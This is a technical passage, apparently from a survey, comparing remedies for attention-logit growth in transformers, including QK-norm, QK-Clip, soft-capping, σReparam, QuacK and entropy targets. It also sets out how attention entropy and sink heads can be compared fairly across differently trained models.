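Zhai and colleagues applied σReparam to every linear layer in the eight vision transformer settings, seven of which had previously diverged. All eight converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4%, even without the normalisation layers before each block, whose removal usually makes training less stable. σReparam also stabilised translation models with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers, the depth at which two of three ordinary DeepNorm runs had diverged.

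The learned scalar is essential because a fixed spectral norm of 1 restricts what the layer can compute. With a simplified recipe without warmup or weight decay, σReparam reached 81.9%, while dividing by the spectral norm without the scalar reached only 69.8%.

σReparam slows the growth of the logits but does not set a maximum, because the scalar γ can keep growing. It also changes every linear layer, so its success does not show that the query and key matrices were the ones that needed changing.

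### Normalising queries and keys

QK-norm acts on the vectors instead of the weights. In the version that most language models use, each head computes

q̂ = g_q ⊙ q / rms(q)  and  k̂ = g_k ⊙ k / rms(k)

before taking the dot product. Here rms is the root mean square of a vector's components, ⊙ means component-by-component multiplication, and g_q and g_k are learned gains that start at 1. An earlier version, QK-LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the components.

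While the gains are 1, every query and key has length √d, so their dot product is at most d in magnitude. The usual division by √d reduces this bound to √d. For a head dimension of 64, all logits lie between −8 and 8, however large the weight matrices become.

Researchers had proposed normalising queries and keys by 2020, but the method became prominent through very large vision models. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that Dehghani and colleagues saw attention logits grow while training a 22-billion-parameter vision transformer, and solved the problem with QK-LayerNorm.

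Wortsman and colleagues showed that the same failure occurs in small models if the learning rate is high enough. This made it affordable to study. To compare methods, they defined learning-rate sensitivity:

S = average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

where ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training and ℓ* is the best final loss at any of the rates. They used seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Suppose a model starts at a loss of 10.4, reaches 3.0 at four of the rates and diverges at the other three. Each failed run counts as 7.4, since the formula caps its loss at the starting value, and the sensitivity is 3 × 7.4/7, or about 3.2. A model that trained equally well at every rate would score 0.

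Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates, but a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained with it at a learning rate of 0.3. QK-norm widened the range of usable learning rates, though the choice still mattered because sensitivity to the learning rate rose with model size. The logits had grown because the queries and keys became longer, not because they became better aligned, and QK-norm removes growth of this kind.

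Their results also suggest a way to decide whether a model needs QK-norm. They extrapolated the largest logits from smaller models and predicted that a larger model without QK-norm would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained that model and confirmed the prediction.

### Comparing remedies by learning-rate sensitivity

Hong and Lee used the same measure to compare several forms of attention. Lower scores are better.

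| Method | Learning-rate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 2.30 |
| Softmax over a local window | 2.20 |
| σReparam | 2.18 |
| Sigmoid kernel | 1.97 |
| ELU+1 kernel | 1.95 |
| QK-LayerNorm | 1.14 |
| ReLU kernel | 1.03 |

The kernel methods replace softmax. The ReLU kernel sets the negative components of each query and key to zero, takes their dot products and divides each one by their sum. If every key doubles in length, every dot product doubles and the division cancels the change, so growth in the vectors cannot sharpen attention. With 200 tokens, entropy stayed between 4.9 and 5.0 nats as the standard deviation of the inputs rose from 1 to 8. Softmax entropy fell almost to zero over the same range.

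The drawback is that a head can no longer sharpen its attention by lengthening its queries. It can put all its weight on one token only if no other key shares a positive component with the query, which is hard to achieve in a long text.

These scores come only from Hong and Lee's small attention-only model, with five runs at each learning rate. They trained it with plain gradient descent, whereas the argument for σReparam concerns Adam's updates. σReparam's score of 2.18 is weak evidence of how it would perform in a language model.

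Wortsman and colleagues point out that the measure loses its meaning if a method changes what the learning rate does. σReparam does this to some extent. Doubling W leaves Ŵ unchanged, so an update of the same size has less effect as W grows. The same is true of the query and key matrices under QK-norm. The measure still shows how well a method tolerates a poorly chosen learning rate, but it does not compare the methods at equal effective step sizes.

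### How QK-norm can fail

The learned gains in QK-norm can undo the normalisation. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a family of transformers that fill in missing labels in tables. These models also multiplied the logits by learned scales, which kept growing in longer runs and larger models. Without QK-norm, this growth preceded abrupt jumps in gradient norm and loss. With QK-norm, the gains and a separate query scale kept growing in one layer while the loss stayed almost flat, so monitoring the loss alone would have missed the growth. The gradient norm rose only later.

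The logits scale with the product of the query gains, the key gains and any separate logit scale, so if all three triple, the logits grow by a factor of 27. Qu and colleagues removed the gains and kept one learned coefficient per head, which also adjusts for the length of the table. Weight decay pulls that coefficient towards zero. Their training runs were then stable in models of up to 214 million parameters.

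They suggest that sharp attention may reinforce itself because it produces larger outputs. The average of 100 unrelated value vectors of length 1 has a length of only about 0.1, because the vectors partly cancel, while a head that attends to one token outputs a vector of length 1. If the larger output lowers the loss, training will make attention even sharper. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but normalising the attention output, which should break the loop, did stabilise development runs. It also lowered accuracy in short tests.

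A second problem arises when the normalisation covers a whole layer instead of each head. Layer-wise QK-norm fixes only the combined length of all the heads' queries, so one head can have a very long query if the others have short ones. With 32 heads of dimension 128, a single head could in principle account for all of the combined length in both queries and keys, and its logits could then reach 362, compared with 11.3 under per-head normalisation.

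*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) describes a milder form of this in an 8.9-billion-parameter language model built on the open model OLMo-3-7B. A few heads developed much larger query and key weights than the rest, their attention became highly concentrated, and the gradient norm eventually spiked. In matched tests, the problem appeared when training combined the Muon optimiser with layer-wise normalisation. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, which ties the heads' updates together. Switching to per-head normalisation kept the logits bounded.

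Even so, the Intern-NCP Team kept the layer-wise version in its main runs for a fair comparison with OLMo-3-7B, and completed training on 5.73 trillion tokens. The imbalance is therefore a risk but does not always make training fail. Wortsman and colleagues also found that per-head normalisation worked better than normalising across the full width, so there is little reason to choose the layer-wise version for a new model.

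QK-norm does not help if large logits are not the problem. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) trained language models without residual connections. With QK-norm, the loss levelled off near 7.4 within a few hundred steps. It reached 2.67 when they instead multiplied the logits in layer ℓ by β^(−ℓ), with β greater than 1, which made attention flatter in deeper layers.

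The loss of 7.4 is almost the same as the 7.38 at which the models stalled when Ji and colleagues used a default initialisation. This suggests a general failure of information to pass through a deep model without residual connections, rather than damage specific to QK-norm. Normalisation also erases any scale that the initialisation gave the queries and keys, and that scale was part of the method for training these models.

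### Normalising only the keys

Under QK-norm, all of a head's queries have about the same length, so a query has little control over how sharp its own attention is. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, therefore normalise the keys to length 1 and leave the queries alone. The logit becomes

a = ‖q‖ cos(q, k)

with no division by √d. The angle decides how the tokens rank, and the length of the query decides how sharply attention favours the top ones. In ordinary attention a long key can raise its logit for many queries at once. QUEST removes that possibility.

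On a very small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, QUEST reached 73.4% accuracy and ordinary attention 72.6%. Three versions of QK-norm scored between 71.6% and 72.5%. For larger models, a short training recipe gave these results:

| Attention | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Crashed | Crashed |
| QK-norm | 79.0% | 72.5% |
| QUEST | 79.7% | 74.9% |

QK-norm thus reduced accuracy slightly where ordinary attention was already stable, and made training possible where ordinary attention was unstable. The differences were smaller in a language model with 90 million parameters. Test perplexity was 28.9 with ordinary attention, 28.6 with QK-norm and 28.5 with QUEST.

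QK-norm failed almost completely on an artificial task. The model had to find the one vector in a sequence that came from a different distribution, and about half the examples also contained an easier clue that worked only in those examples. QUEST learned the full solution in 58% of runs across all settings, while the QK-norm versions almost never did. Part of the reason is that a vector's length helped to identify the target, and normalising both queries and keys discards that length. The task was built to expose this weakness, so it gives little evidence of how often the weakness matters.

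QUEST does not limit query length, so a query of length 100 could still produce logits of up to 100, and entropy could fall to zero. In the experiments, normalising the keys also kept query lengths stable, which fits the idea that long keys and long queries drive each other's growth. Query lengths may not stay stable in other runs, so they are worth monitoring.

### Clipping after an update

QK-Clip leaves the attention calculation as it is and intervenes only when a head's logits become too large. Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, describe the procedure, which runs after every optimiser step:

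1. For each head, find the largest logit S_max since the previous step.
2. Compute γ = min(1, t/S_max), where t is the threshold, for example 100.
3. Multiply the head's query and key matrices by √γ each.

If the largest logit is 400 and the threshold is 100, γ is 0.25. Each matrix shrinks by half, so every logit in the head falls to a quarter of its value. A head whose largest logit is below the threshold does not change.

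QK-Clip is more selective than QK-norm and adds no computation to the finished model. But reading the largest logit requires custom attention software during training. The correction also comes after the large logits have affected one forward pass and one set of gradients. A fixed threshold of 100 could also suddenly flatten the attention of healthy sink heads whose logits are much larger.

Soft-capping applies the limit inside the forward pass. It replaces each logit a with

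c tanh(a/c)

which always lies between −c and c. Anson and Aitchison cite Google's Gemma 2 as a model that uses it. With c = 30, a logit of 10 hardly changes, becoming 9.6, while logits of 60 and 90 become 28.9 and 29.9. The gap between the last two shrinks from 30 to less than 1, so a head with very large logits can lose the ability to tell its best candidates apart. As the experiments of Xie and colleagues showed, the gradients also have to include the cap's derivative.

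### Latent attention and the case against QK-norm

One reason Moonshot's procedure mattered is that QK-norm seemed not to work with multi-head latent attention, or MLA. To save memory during text generation, MLA stores a short vector c for each past token instead of its full keys and values. A key is cW for some learned matrix W, but the program never has to compute it for past tokens. Since

q · (cW) = (qWᵀ) · c

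it can transform the current query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors. QK-norm appears to spoil this, because the root mean square of a key depends on the full key.

QK-Clip avoids the problem by changing only weights. In MLA, all heads share the part of the key that encodes position, so shrinking it to fix one head would affect the others. QK-Clip instead applies the full factor γ to the matching part of that head's query.

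Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, showed that QK-norm and MLA are compatible after all. The normalised key is g_k ⊙ (cW) / rms(cW), so the logit, apart from the usual factor of 1/√d, is

[(q̂ ⊙ g_k)Wᵀ · c] × 1/rms(cW)

The gains do not depend on the token, so the program can fold them into the query. It then needs the full key only to compute a single number, 1/rms(cW), which it can do when the token first arrives and store the result alongside c. Heads that share keys also share this number. The result equals ordinary QK-norm, apart from rounding.

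In a test layer with the dimensions of a large DeepSeek model, the extra numbers added 2 megabytes to a 72-megabyte store. Generation slowed by 1% to 1.9% for contexts between 4,000 and 256,000 tokens.

Han and colleagues then trained two models with 400 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, one with QK-norm and one with QK-Clip. The QK-norm model had a lower training loss throughout, and its average accuracy on eight tests was 46.3%, compared with 44.8% for the QK-Clip model. At a learning rate of 0.02, set deliberately too high, the QK-Clip model diverged at step 884, while the QK-norm model kept improving. This is the most direct comparison of the two methods, although both models were small. It does not show that QK-Clip was a poor choice for Kimi K2, which is far larger and was trained at a learning rate chosen for it.

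### Limiting the change in the logits

Anson and Aitchison's own method, QuacK, limits how fast the logits change instead of how large they are. If an update changes the queries by ΔQ and the keys by ΔK, the logits change by approximately

(Q ΔKᵀ + ΔQ Kᵀ) / √d

The first term grows with the size of the queries and the second with the size of the keys. As the weights grow, updates of the same size therefore have larger and larger effects on the logits. To compensate, QuacK makes the learning rate for each matrix inversely proportional to the norm of the other:

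η_Q ∝ 1/‖W_K‖  and  η_K ∝ 1/‖W_Q‖

For each head, the program records the norms of the query and key matrices at the start of training and adjusts both matrices' learning rates before each step. If the key matrix's norm has tripled, the query matrix learns at a third of its original rate. The only extra setting is the initial learning rate for queries and keys relative to the rest of the model.

This fits the evidence that query and key updates help cause divergence. Anson and Aitchison also found that, at a base learning rate of 0.03, lowering the rate for the query and key weights alone stabilised a run that otherwise failed.

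They compared the methods on models with about 1 billion parameters. At a low learning rate, the methods performed almost equally. At higher rates, the results differed:

- With standard attention, QK-norm had the lowest loss and QuacK was slightly behind.
- With MLA, QuacK did better than QK-Clip and better than fixed, lower learning rates for queries and keys.
- At the highest rate, QK-Clip was unstable with either of the thresholds that they tried, 30 and 100.

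QuacK also trained about 10% faster than QK-norm, because it adds nothing to the attention calculation. Anson and Aitchison ruled out QK-norm for MLA as inefficient, but Han and colleagues' result has since removed that objection. QuacK's remaining advantages are that it is faster and does not change the architecture.

The runs lasted only 5,000 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, which is a short test for a method that limits the change per step but not the total. Logits that rise by 0.01 per step would rise by 50 over 5,000 steps and by 1,000 over 100,000 steps. Qi and colleagues' cap on weight updates has the same limitation.

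### Setting a target for entropy

The most direct approach is to add entropy to the training objective. *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) does this for value functions, which are reinforcement learning networks that estimate how much future reward an action will bring. Its transformer treats each number describing the situation or the action as a token, and a special value token collects the information for the final estimate.

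Larger versions of this model performed worse. In one set of robot tasks, average success fell from 46% to 6% as the network grew from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters, and attention entropy fell as well. TQL counters this with a bonus for entropy in each layer ℓ. The network minimises its usual loss plus

−(1/L) Σ α_ℓ H_ℓ

where L is the number of layers, H_ℓ is the layer's average attention entropy and α_ℓ is the strength of the bonus. A second loss adjusts that strength:

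(1/L) Σ α_ℓ (H_ℓ − H_target)

Gradient descent on this second loss raises α_ℓ when entropy is below the target, which strengthens the bonus, and lowers α_ℓ when entropy is above it. Dong and colleagues call α_ℓ a temperature, following a convention in reinforcement learning, but it is not used in the softmax. Because α_ℓ stays positive, the method can stop pushing entropy up but never pushes it down, so the target acts as a floor.

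The two losses need separate updates. The paper also writes them as a sum, but the terms containing H_ℓ cancel in that sum, so minimizing it would not control entropy. The paper's algorithm avoids this by using the first loss to train only the network and the second to train only α_ℓ.

From the smallest network to the largest, TQL's average performance on 25 tasks improved by 43%, while that of earlier methods fell by an average of 10.6%. Removing the entropy bonus from the largest network lowered performance substantially. Using a bonus of fixed strength, or a single α for all layers and tokens, worked better than using no bonus but worse than the full method.

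This contrasts with the language model experiments of Zhu and colleagues, where an entropy floor brought almost no benefit. One likely reason is that broad attention suits a value function, because most of the numbers that describe a robot and its surroundings matter for predicting reward, while a language model often needs to find one particular word. Value functions also learn partly from their own earlier estimates, so errors from attending to too few tokens can feed back into training.

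QK-norm may not be enough in this setting because the sequences are short. With a head dimension of 64 and gains of 1, a token whose key lines up perfectly with the query has a logit 8 higher than those of unrelated tokens. It would get 99% of the attention among 40 tokens, with an entropy of only 0.12 nats, but 42% among 4,096 tokens, with an entropy of 5.5 nats. This argument rests only on arithmetic. Dong and colleagues' main experiments do not include QK-norm, so they don't show whether it would have worked as well.

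The results also don't prove that low entropy was the underlying problem, since the bonus usually shrinks the logits too. The method requires computing the entropy of every query at every step, with gradients, which takes little compute for short sequences but is awkward for long texts. And because H_ℓ is an average, some queries can still collapse while higher entropy in others keeps the average up.

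### Which methods control entropy

Of these methods, only TQL responds to entropy itself, and it encourages a minimum entropy without guaranteeing one. The ReLU kernel prevents growing vectors from lowering entropy. Guaranteeing a minimum requires changing the attention weights after softmax, such as by mixing in a fixed share of uniform attention.

The other methods limit logits or the updates that change them. Even the tightest of these limits permits collapse. Under QK-norm with a head dimension of 64 and no gains, logits can differ by at most 16. If one key points in the same direction as the query and 4,095 others point the opposite way, entropy is 0.008 nats. Looser limits, such as a clipping threshold of 100, permit even sharper attention. When these methods keep entropy high in practice, it is because training no longer drives the logits to extremes. Sharp attention remains possible,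 which is an advantage for language models because they need some sharp heads.

Developers of open models have not settled on one approach. Kimi K2 uses QK-Clip, OLMo-3 uses layer-wise QK-norm, Gemma 2 caps its logits, and Kumo Tabular uses QK-norm without gains and adds one scale per head. For a new language model, per-head QK-norm has the strongest evidence, and the growth of its gains is the first thing to monitor. The table gives a starting point for other situations.

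| Symptom | Remedy to try first | What it limits | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits grow in many heads and the loss oscillates | Per-head QK-norm | Logits | Learned gains and any other scale on the logits |
| Gains keep growing under QK-norm while the loss is flat | Remove the gains and keep one scale per head, with weight decay | Logits | The remaining scale |
| A few heads dominate under layer-wise QK-norm | Per-head QK-norm | Logits | Query and key norms in each head |
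| Logits grow in a few heads, and the architecture has to stay the same | QK-Clip, with a threshold based on healthy values | Logits | Sink heads and high learning rates |
| Logits grow in a model with latent attention | QK-norm with one stored number per key, or QuacK if training speed matters more | Logits, or their change per step | Slow growth over a long run with QuacK |
| Training is unstable at many settings, and the fault may not be in attention | σReparam, or a cap on weight updates | Growth of all weight matrices | The learned scalars |
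| QK-norm is stable but less accurate than ordinary attention | QUEST | Key length | Query length |
| A larger value function attends to fewer tokens and performs worse | An entropy target for each layer | Entropy | Individual queries, which the average can hide |
| The loss stalls early without large logits | A different initialisation or temperature by depth | Neither logits nor entropy directly | Whether the tokens' representations have become alike |
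| Entropy is low but the loss is healthy | None | – | Sink mass and what the heads attend to |

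## Comparing sharp heads across differently trained models

A head's sharpness depends on its task and on how far apart the model's architecture and optimiser let its logits get. Limiting the logits therefore changes what an entropy value means. If a model with QK-norm has fewer sharp heads than one without it, its heads may have learned to perform different tasks, or the same tasks with smaller gaps between their logits.

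### The logit range that a sharp head needs

Suppose all of a query's logits for n visible tokens lie within a range of width R. One token gets the most weight if it has the highest logit in the range and every other token has the lowest. Each rival then gets e^(−R) times the leader's weight, so the leader's weight is at most

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−R))

For the leader to reach a weight of p, the range must satisfy

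R ≥ ln((n − 1)p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.9, this is 10.5 at 4,096 tokens and 14.0 at 131,072. Doubling the text length adds only 0.69, and raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4.

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, derive the same expression for a head whose distractors all have equal logits. They add that a head could work with a smaller maximum gap by suppressing particular positions. The gap to the closest distractors can be smaller, but the gap to the lowest ones must then be larger, so the full logit range never falls below the limit.

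With per-head QK-norm, unit gains and a head size of 128, logits lie between −11.3 and 11.3. One key can therefore lead the others by up to 22.6, which is enough to get 0.9 of the weight at either 4,096 or 131,072 tokens. But it gets that full lead only if the other keys point directly away from the query. If their logits are near zero instead, a perfectly aligned key leads by only 11.3 and gets 0.95 of the weight at 4,096 tokens but 0.38 at 131,072. To give it 0.9 at the longer length, training has to lower the other logits to about −2.7, which is possible if the keys share a component that points away from the query.

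Smaller gains or a tight soft cap can rule out sharp heads. If every query and key gain equals γ, the logit range shrinks to 22.6γ². A weight of 0.9 is then impossible at 4,096 tokens when γ is below 0.68, and at 131,072 tokens when γ is below 0.79. A soft cap of c allows a range of just under 2c, so caps below about 5.3 and 7.0 rule out the same weight at those two lengths.

| Limit, for a head size of 128 | Logit range | Largest possible weight, 4,096 tokens | Largest possible weight, 131,072 tokens |
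|---|---|---|---|
| QK-norm, gains of 1 | 22.6 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| QK-norm, gains of 0.8 | 14.5 | 0.998 | 0.94 |
| QK-norm, gains of 0.6 | 8.1 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Soft cap of 30 | 60 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| Soft cap of 5 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.14 |

At 4,096 tokens, if two heads had the same query and key directions, one with gains of 1 could have an entropy of nearly zero while the other, with gains of 0.6, had an entropy of 5.2 nats.

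After training, models with QK-norm can usually produce larger logits than they need. Han and colleagues found that the largest logit under QK-norm rose slowly and then levelled off, which they attribute to growth in the learned gains. In the small models that Liao and Liang trained, with a head size of 64, the final gains limited logits to a maximum magnitude of 20 to 52, depending on the model. These figures overstate the usable range because they come from the largest gain in each model, and a logit can reach the limit only if the query and key have all their length in the component with that gain.

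Without normalisation, the optimiser affects the range of the logits through the weights. *MERIT* (2025), a paper on training with large batches, proves that the largest logit is at most √d × M_Q M_K C², where d is the head size, M_Q and M_K are the largest entries of the query and key matrices, and C is the sum of the absolute values in a token's vector. For a model of width 1,024 with a head size of 64 and largest entries of 0.1, the bound is about 53,000, which is far too loose to show whether a head could be sharp, so the logits have to be measured.

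### Sharpness that varies from token to token

Even when QK-norm gives all of a head's queries the same length, one query can have much lower entropy than another if a single key matches it far better than the rest. In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on the lengths of their query and key vectors. In models with 190 million parameters, they swapped the lengths of key vectors between texts and left the directions unchanged. The loss rose by 0.19 in the ordinary model and by 0.0001 in the model with QK-norm, which suggests that normalisation had removed the information in the key lengths.

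But they had exchanged the combined length across all twelve heads, which their layer-wise QK-norm holds constant. When they exchanged lengths separately for each head, the loss rose by 0.77 in the ordinary model and 0.63 in the normalised one. Doing the same with query lengths raised it by 0.18 and 0.10. Individual heads under layer-wise QK-norm can therefore still make their attention sharper for some tokens than for others. Per-head QK-norm mostly prevents this, so a comparison has to state which version each model uses.

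Tao and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without QK-norm, one run of each. Their validation losses were almost the same, at 2.90 and 2.89 respectively. On texts of 32 tokens, the first token received 21.1% of attention with QK-norm and 22.5% without it. At 512 tokens, it received slightly more with QK-norm (4.2%) than without it (3.9%). Which design appears to have stronger sinks therefore depends on the text length tested.

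The ordinary model also distinguished planted evidence from distracting text slightly better. Its signal-to-noise score for attention was 0.27, compared with 0.24 under QK-norm, although the gap almost vanished when the text contained three pieces of evidence. These scores are averages over whole layers, so we can't tell from them whether the ordinary model had sharper retrieval heads or more of them.

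### Heads that can attend to nothing

Some designs give a head an alternative to a sink token. One adds an extra term to the softmax denominator:

α′ⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(aₖ))

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than 1, and the missing share contributes nothing to the output. With b = 0 this is called off-by-one softmax. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b instead learns a value of b for each head, called a sink logit.

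*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the new weights are the ordinary softmax weights multiplied by a single number,

g = 1 / (1 + exp(b − ln Z))

where Z is the sum of exp(aⱼ) over the real tokens. The extra term therefore changes how much a head passes on, but not the relative weights of the tokens it selects.

An output gate changes a head's output but not its softmax. In the form that Fesser and colleagues describe, the gate multiplies each component of the output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector. When these numbers are all close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. The entropy at that query then describes attention weights that barely affect the model, so it makes sense to give such queries less weight in the head's average entropy.

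A value gate scales each value vector before the head mixes them. It can suppress one token and keep another, but attention entropy does not reflect this because the gate acts after the attention weights are computed.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a gate after attention removed sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters, while a gate on the values did not. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that an output gate removes sinks only if it depends on the current token's internal representation and acts separately on each head or channel. Gates that depended only on position or on the token's original embedding left strong sinks.

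### The same preferences with different entropies

Take the earlier head with a lead of 5, which has one content token with a logit of 5 and 99 others with logits of 0. Its entropy is 2.51 nats. Now put it in three models:

- Model A adds a sink token with a logit of 7.7 and a value vector of zero. The sink takes 0.9 of the weight.
- Model B has no sink, but its output gate multiplies the head's output by 0.1.
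- Model C has a learned sink logit of 7.7 and no sink token.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight on content tokens | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy of the weights on real tokens, without rescaling | 0.58 | 2.51 | 0.48 |
| Entropy among content tokens | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Leader's share of the content weight | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Logit range over real tokens | 7.7 | 5 | 5 |

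All three heads produce the same output, a tenth of the same mixture of values. By raw entropy, however, model A's head uses about 1.8 effective tokens and model B's uses 12. An analyst who shortlisted heads with entropies below 1 nat would keep model A's head and discard model B's.

Model C's figure of 0.48 comes from applying the entropy formula to weights that sum to 0.1. Counting the missing 0.9 as another outcome gives 0.58, the same as for model A, and rescaling the content weights to sum to 1 gives 2.51.

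The outputs match for this query but need not match for others. If all 100 logits were 0, so that no content token stood out, the content weight in model C would fall from 0.10 to 0.04. Model B's gate might not change, because it depends on the current token instead of the logits. Model A's sink logit can vary from query to query. If the sink had a substantial value vector, model A's output would also include a term that the other two lack.

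Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained matched models with and without learned sink logits. At 124 million parameters, 6% of attention in the ordinary model went to the first token, while 31% in the other model went to the sink logits, so the additional weight must have come from other tokens. The quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors received 36% of attention in the ordinary model and 20% in the model with sink logits. Ordinary heads seem to put unneeded attention on many tokens that contribute little, so removing the first token alone would not make the two models comparable.

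In gpt-oss-20b, the extra term received 48% of attention in layers limited to a nearby window of text and 34% in full-attention layers. The software that Wang used drops this share before returning the attention weights, so the weights need rescaling. In six of the full-attention layers, the first token still received 9% to 17% of attention. Its value vector in those layers was at least as long as usual, so excluding the token automatically could remove content that the heads use.

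### Measurements of altered designs

Rizwan and colleagues compared four designs in September 2026. They trained models of about 1 million parameters on sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on up to 768, far fewer than the million tokens mentioned in their title. The task was to find a planted value among distractors. Guessing gives 8.3% accuracy, and returning a random value from the text gives 25%.

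Two of the designs were hybrids that used linear attention in six of their eight layers. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size memory instead of weights over tokens. One hybrid also replaced its residual connections with a weighted choice among earlier layers. Each pair of figures in the table is for 96 and 768 tokens.

| Design | Recall (%) | Sink mass | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 32.0, 26.3 | 0.32, 0.13 | 1.63, 3.76 |
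| Softmax with output gate | 28.1, 31.8 | 0.26, 0.10 | 1.40, 3.39 |
| Hybrid | 6.0, 7.3 | 0.18, 0.08 | 2.25, 4.26 |
| Hybrid with weighted layers | 5.7, 7.0 | 0.20, 0.05 | 2.48, 4.38 |

The hybrids never learned the task, and their entropies are averaged over two softmax layers instead of eight, so their higher values are weak evidence about the design. The gate's effect on sinks is also unclear. Sink mass in the ordinary model ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 across three seeds, a spread much larger than the difference between the two softmax designs. The gate also stayed mostly open, averaging 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the large models where gating removed sinks.

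Text length matters more here than the choice between the two softmax designs. Sink mass in the ordinary model fell by more than half between 96 and 768 tokens. Rizwan and colleagues point out that it nevertheless grew from about 30 times an even split to 97 times. The ratio still rises, from about 7 to 16, when the causal mask is taken into account.

The training objective had a clearer effect than the gate. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the ordinary model to predict only the final answer, instead of a token at every position, sink mass fell from 0.32 to 0.05 while recall hardly changed. Two models with the same architecture can therefore have very different raw entropies if they were trained on different objectives.

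In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) show that low entropy can accompany both good and very poor performance. They trained 500-million-parameter language models with several altered forms of attention. In one, each token's attention logit was computed from its own query and key, so every query ranked the tokens it could see in the same order. This model averaged 39.3% on seven language tasks, no better than guessing, while the model with ordinary attention averaged 51.9%. The altered model's entropy was very low, with most heads concentrated on a few tokens in the middle of the text, but the top layers of the ordinary model also had low entropy.

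Alternating the altered layers with ordinary ones raised the average to 52.9%. Some of the altered layers then acted as sinks with low entropy, while others spread their attention almost evenly. Logits in the altered layers stayed below 10, whereas some had exceeded 1,000 when every layer was altered. Xue and colleagues give entropy only in charts, rescaled from 0 to 1, so their values cannot be compared with measurements in nats.

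The altered form also trained successfully on its own in a 1.7-billion-parameter model with QK-norm, averaging 51.1% compared with 54.2% for ordinary attention. Xue and colleagues credit the normalisation for this success, but note that it also narrows the range of logits. The larger model was trained on three times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of QK-norm.

### A procedure for fair comparison

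1. **Match the input.** Use the same texts, lengths and query positions. If the models split words into tokens differently, add up the weights within each word before computing entropy. Heads with the same layer and number in separately trained models have no special connection, so pair them by what they attend to.

2. **Separate unused attention.** Remove sinks by the same rule in every model, rescale weights that do not sum to 1, and report the removed or missing share. For gated heads, record the gate's value at each query.

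3. **Record what limits the logits.** This includes the gains, whether QK-norm covers a head or a whole layer, any cap or clipping threshold, and the range of logits that each head actually produces on the test texts. A head near its limit may be as sharp as its model allows, even if its entropy is high.

4. **Compare ranks before values.** First find out whether a head is among the sharpest in its own model. A head in the sharpest 5% of both models is a better match than two heads that happen to have entropies of 1 nat.

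5. **Confirm the function.** Ablate each head after any output gate, and compare the damage with that from ablating other heads in the same model. If both heads seem to find subjects, test both on the same syntactic examples.

6. **Repeat with other seeds.** A difference between two designs means little if two runs of the same design differ as much.

Ranks are more robust than raw values, but a change in logit scale can still reverse them. The head with a lead of 5 has an entropy of 2.51 nats. A head with ten tokens tied at a logit of 20 and 90 others at 0 has an entropy of 2.30 nats, so it ranks as sharper. If larger gains double every logit, the first head's entropy falls to 0.05 nats, while the second's stays at 2.30 because its top ten tokens remain tied. Recomputing entropy from the same logits at several temperatures shows whether a ranking depends on the scale.

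### Do entropy controls change which heads form?

None of these comparisons tracks individual syntax and content heads across matched models with and without an entropy control, so it is unknown whether QK-norm, clipping or capping mostly rescales the heads that would have formed anyway or leads the model to learn different ones.

The experiment by Liao and Liang comes closest. Their 26-million-parameter models read artificial documents in which a later statement replaced an earlier value, and had to report the current value. All the models used per-head QK-norm. In documents that stated the old value three times, both models with initial gains of 2 learned to retrieve the answer by step 5,000, while neither model with initial gains of 1 had done so by step 16,000. In documents that stated the old value sixteen times, models with either setting learned to retrieve the answer by step 1,000.

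Liao and Liang conclude that the final logit range does not explain the two failed runs. Giving one of 224 tokens a weight of 0.9 takes a logit gap of 7.6, and by the end of training the gains in those runs had grown enough from their initial value of 1 to allow logits of 23 and 37. A tight range early in training might explain the failures, because at the start that gap requires a difference in cosine of 0.95 with gains of 1 but only 0.24 with gains of 2. However, they did not save the gains from that period. They also ran only two seeds for each setting and no model without QK-norm, so the experiment shows that a normalisation setting can affect whether retrieval develops, but not what normalisation itself does.

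Random variation between training runs makes it harder to compare sharp heads across models. Liao and Liang edited documents to test whether their trained models, all at least 99.9% accurate, followed the most recent value or the rarest one. In three runs that differed only in their seed, the edit shifted the prediction towards the rarest value in 10%, 48% and 98% of documents. If models trained with the same recipe can differ this much in how they reach the right answer, a few sharp heads found in one QK-norm model but not in one ordinary model could easily be due to chance.
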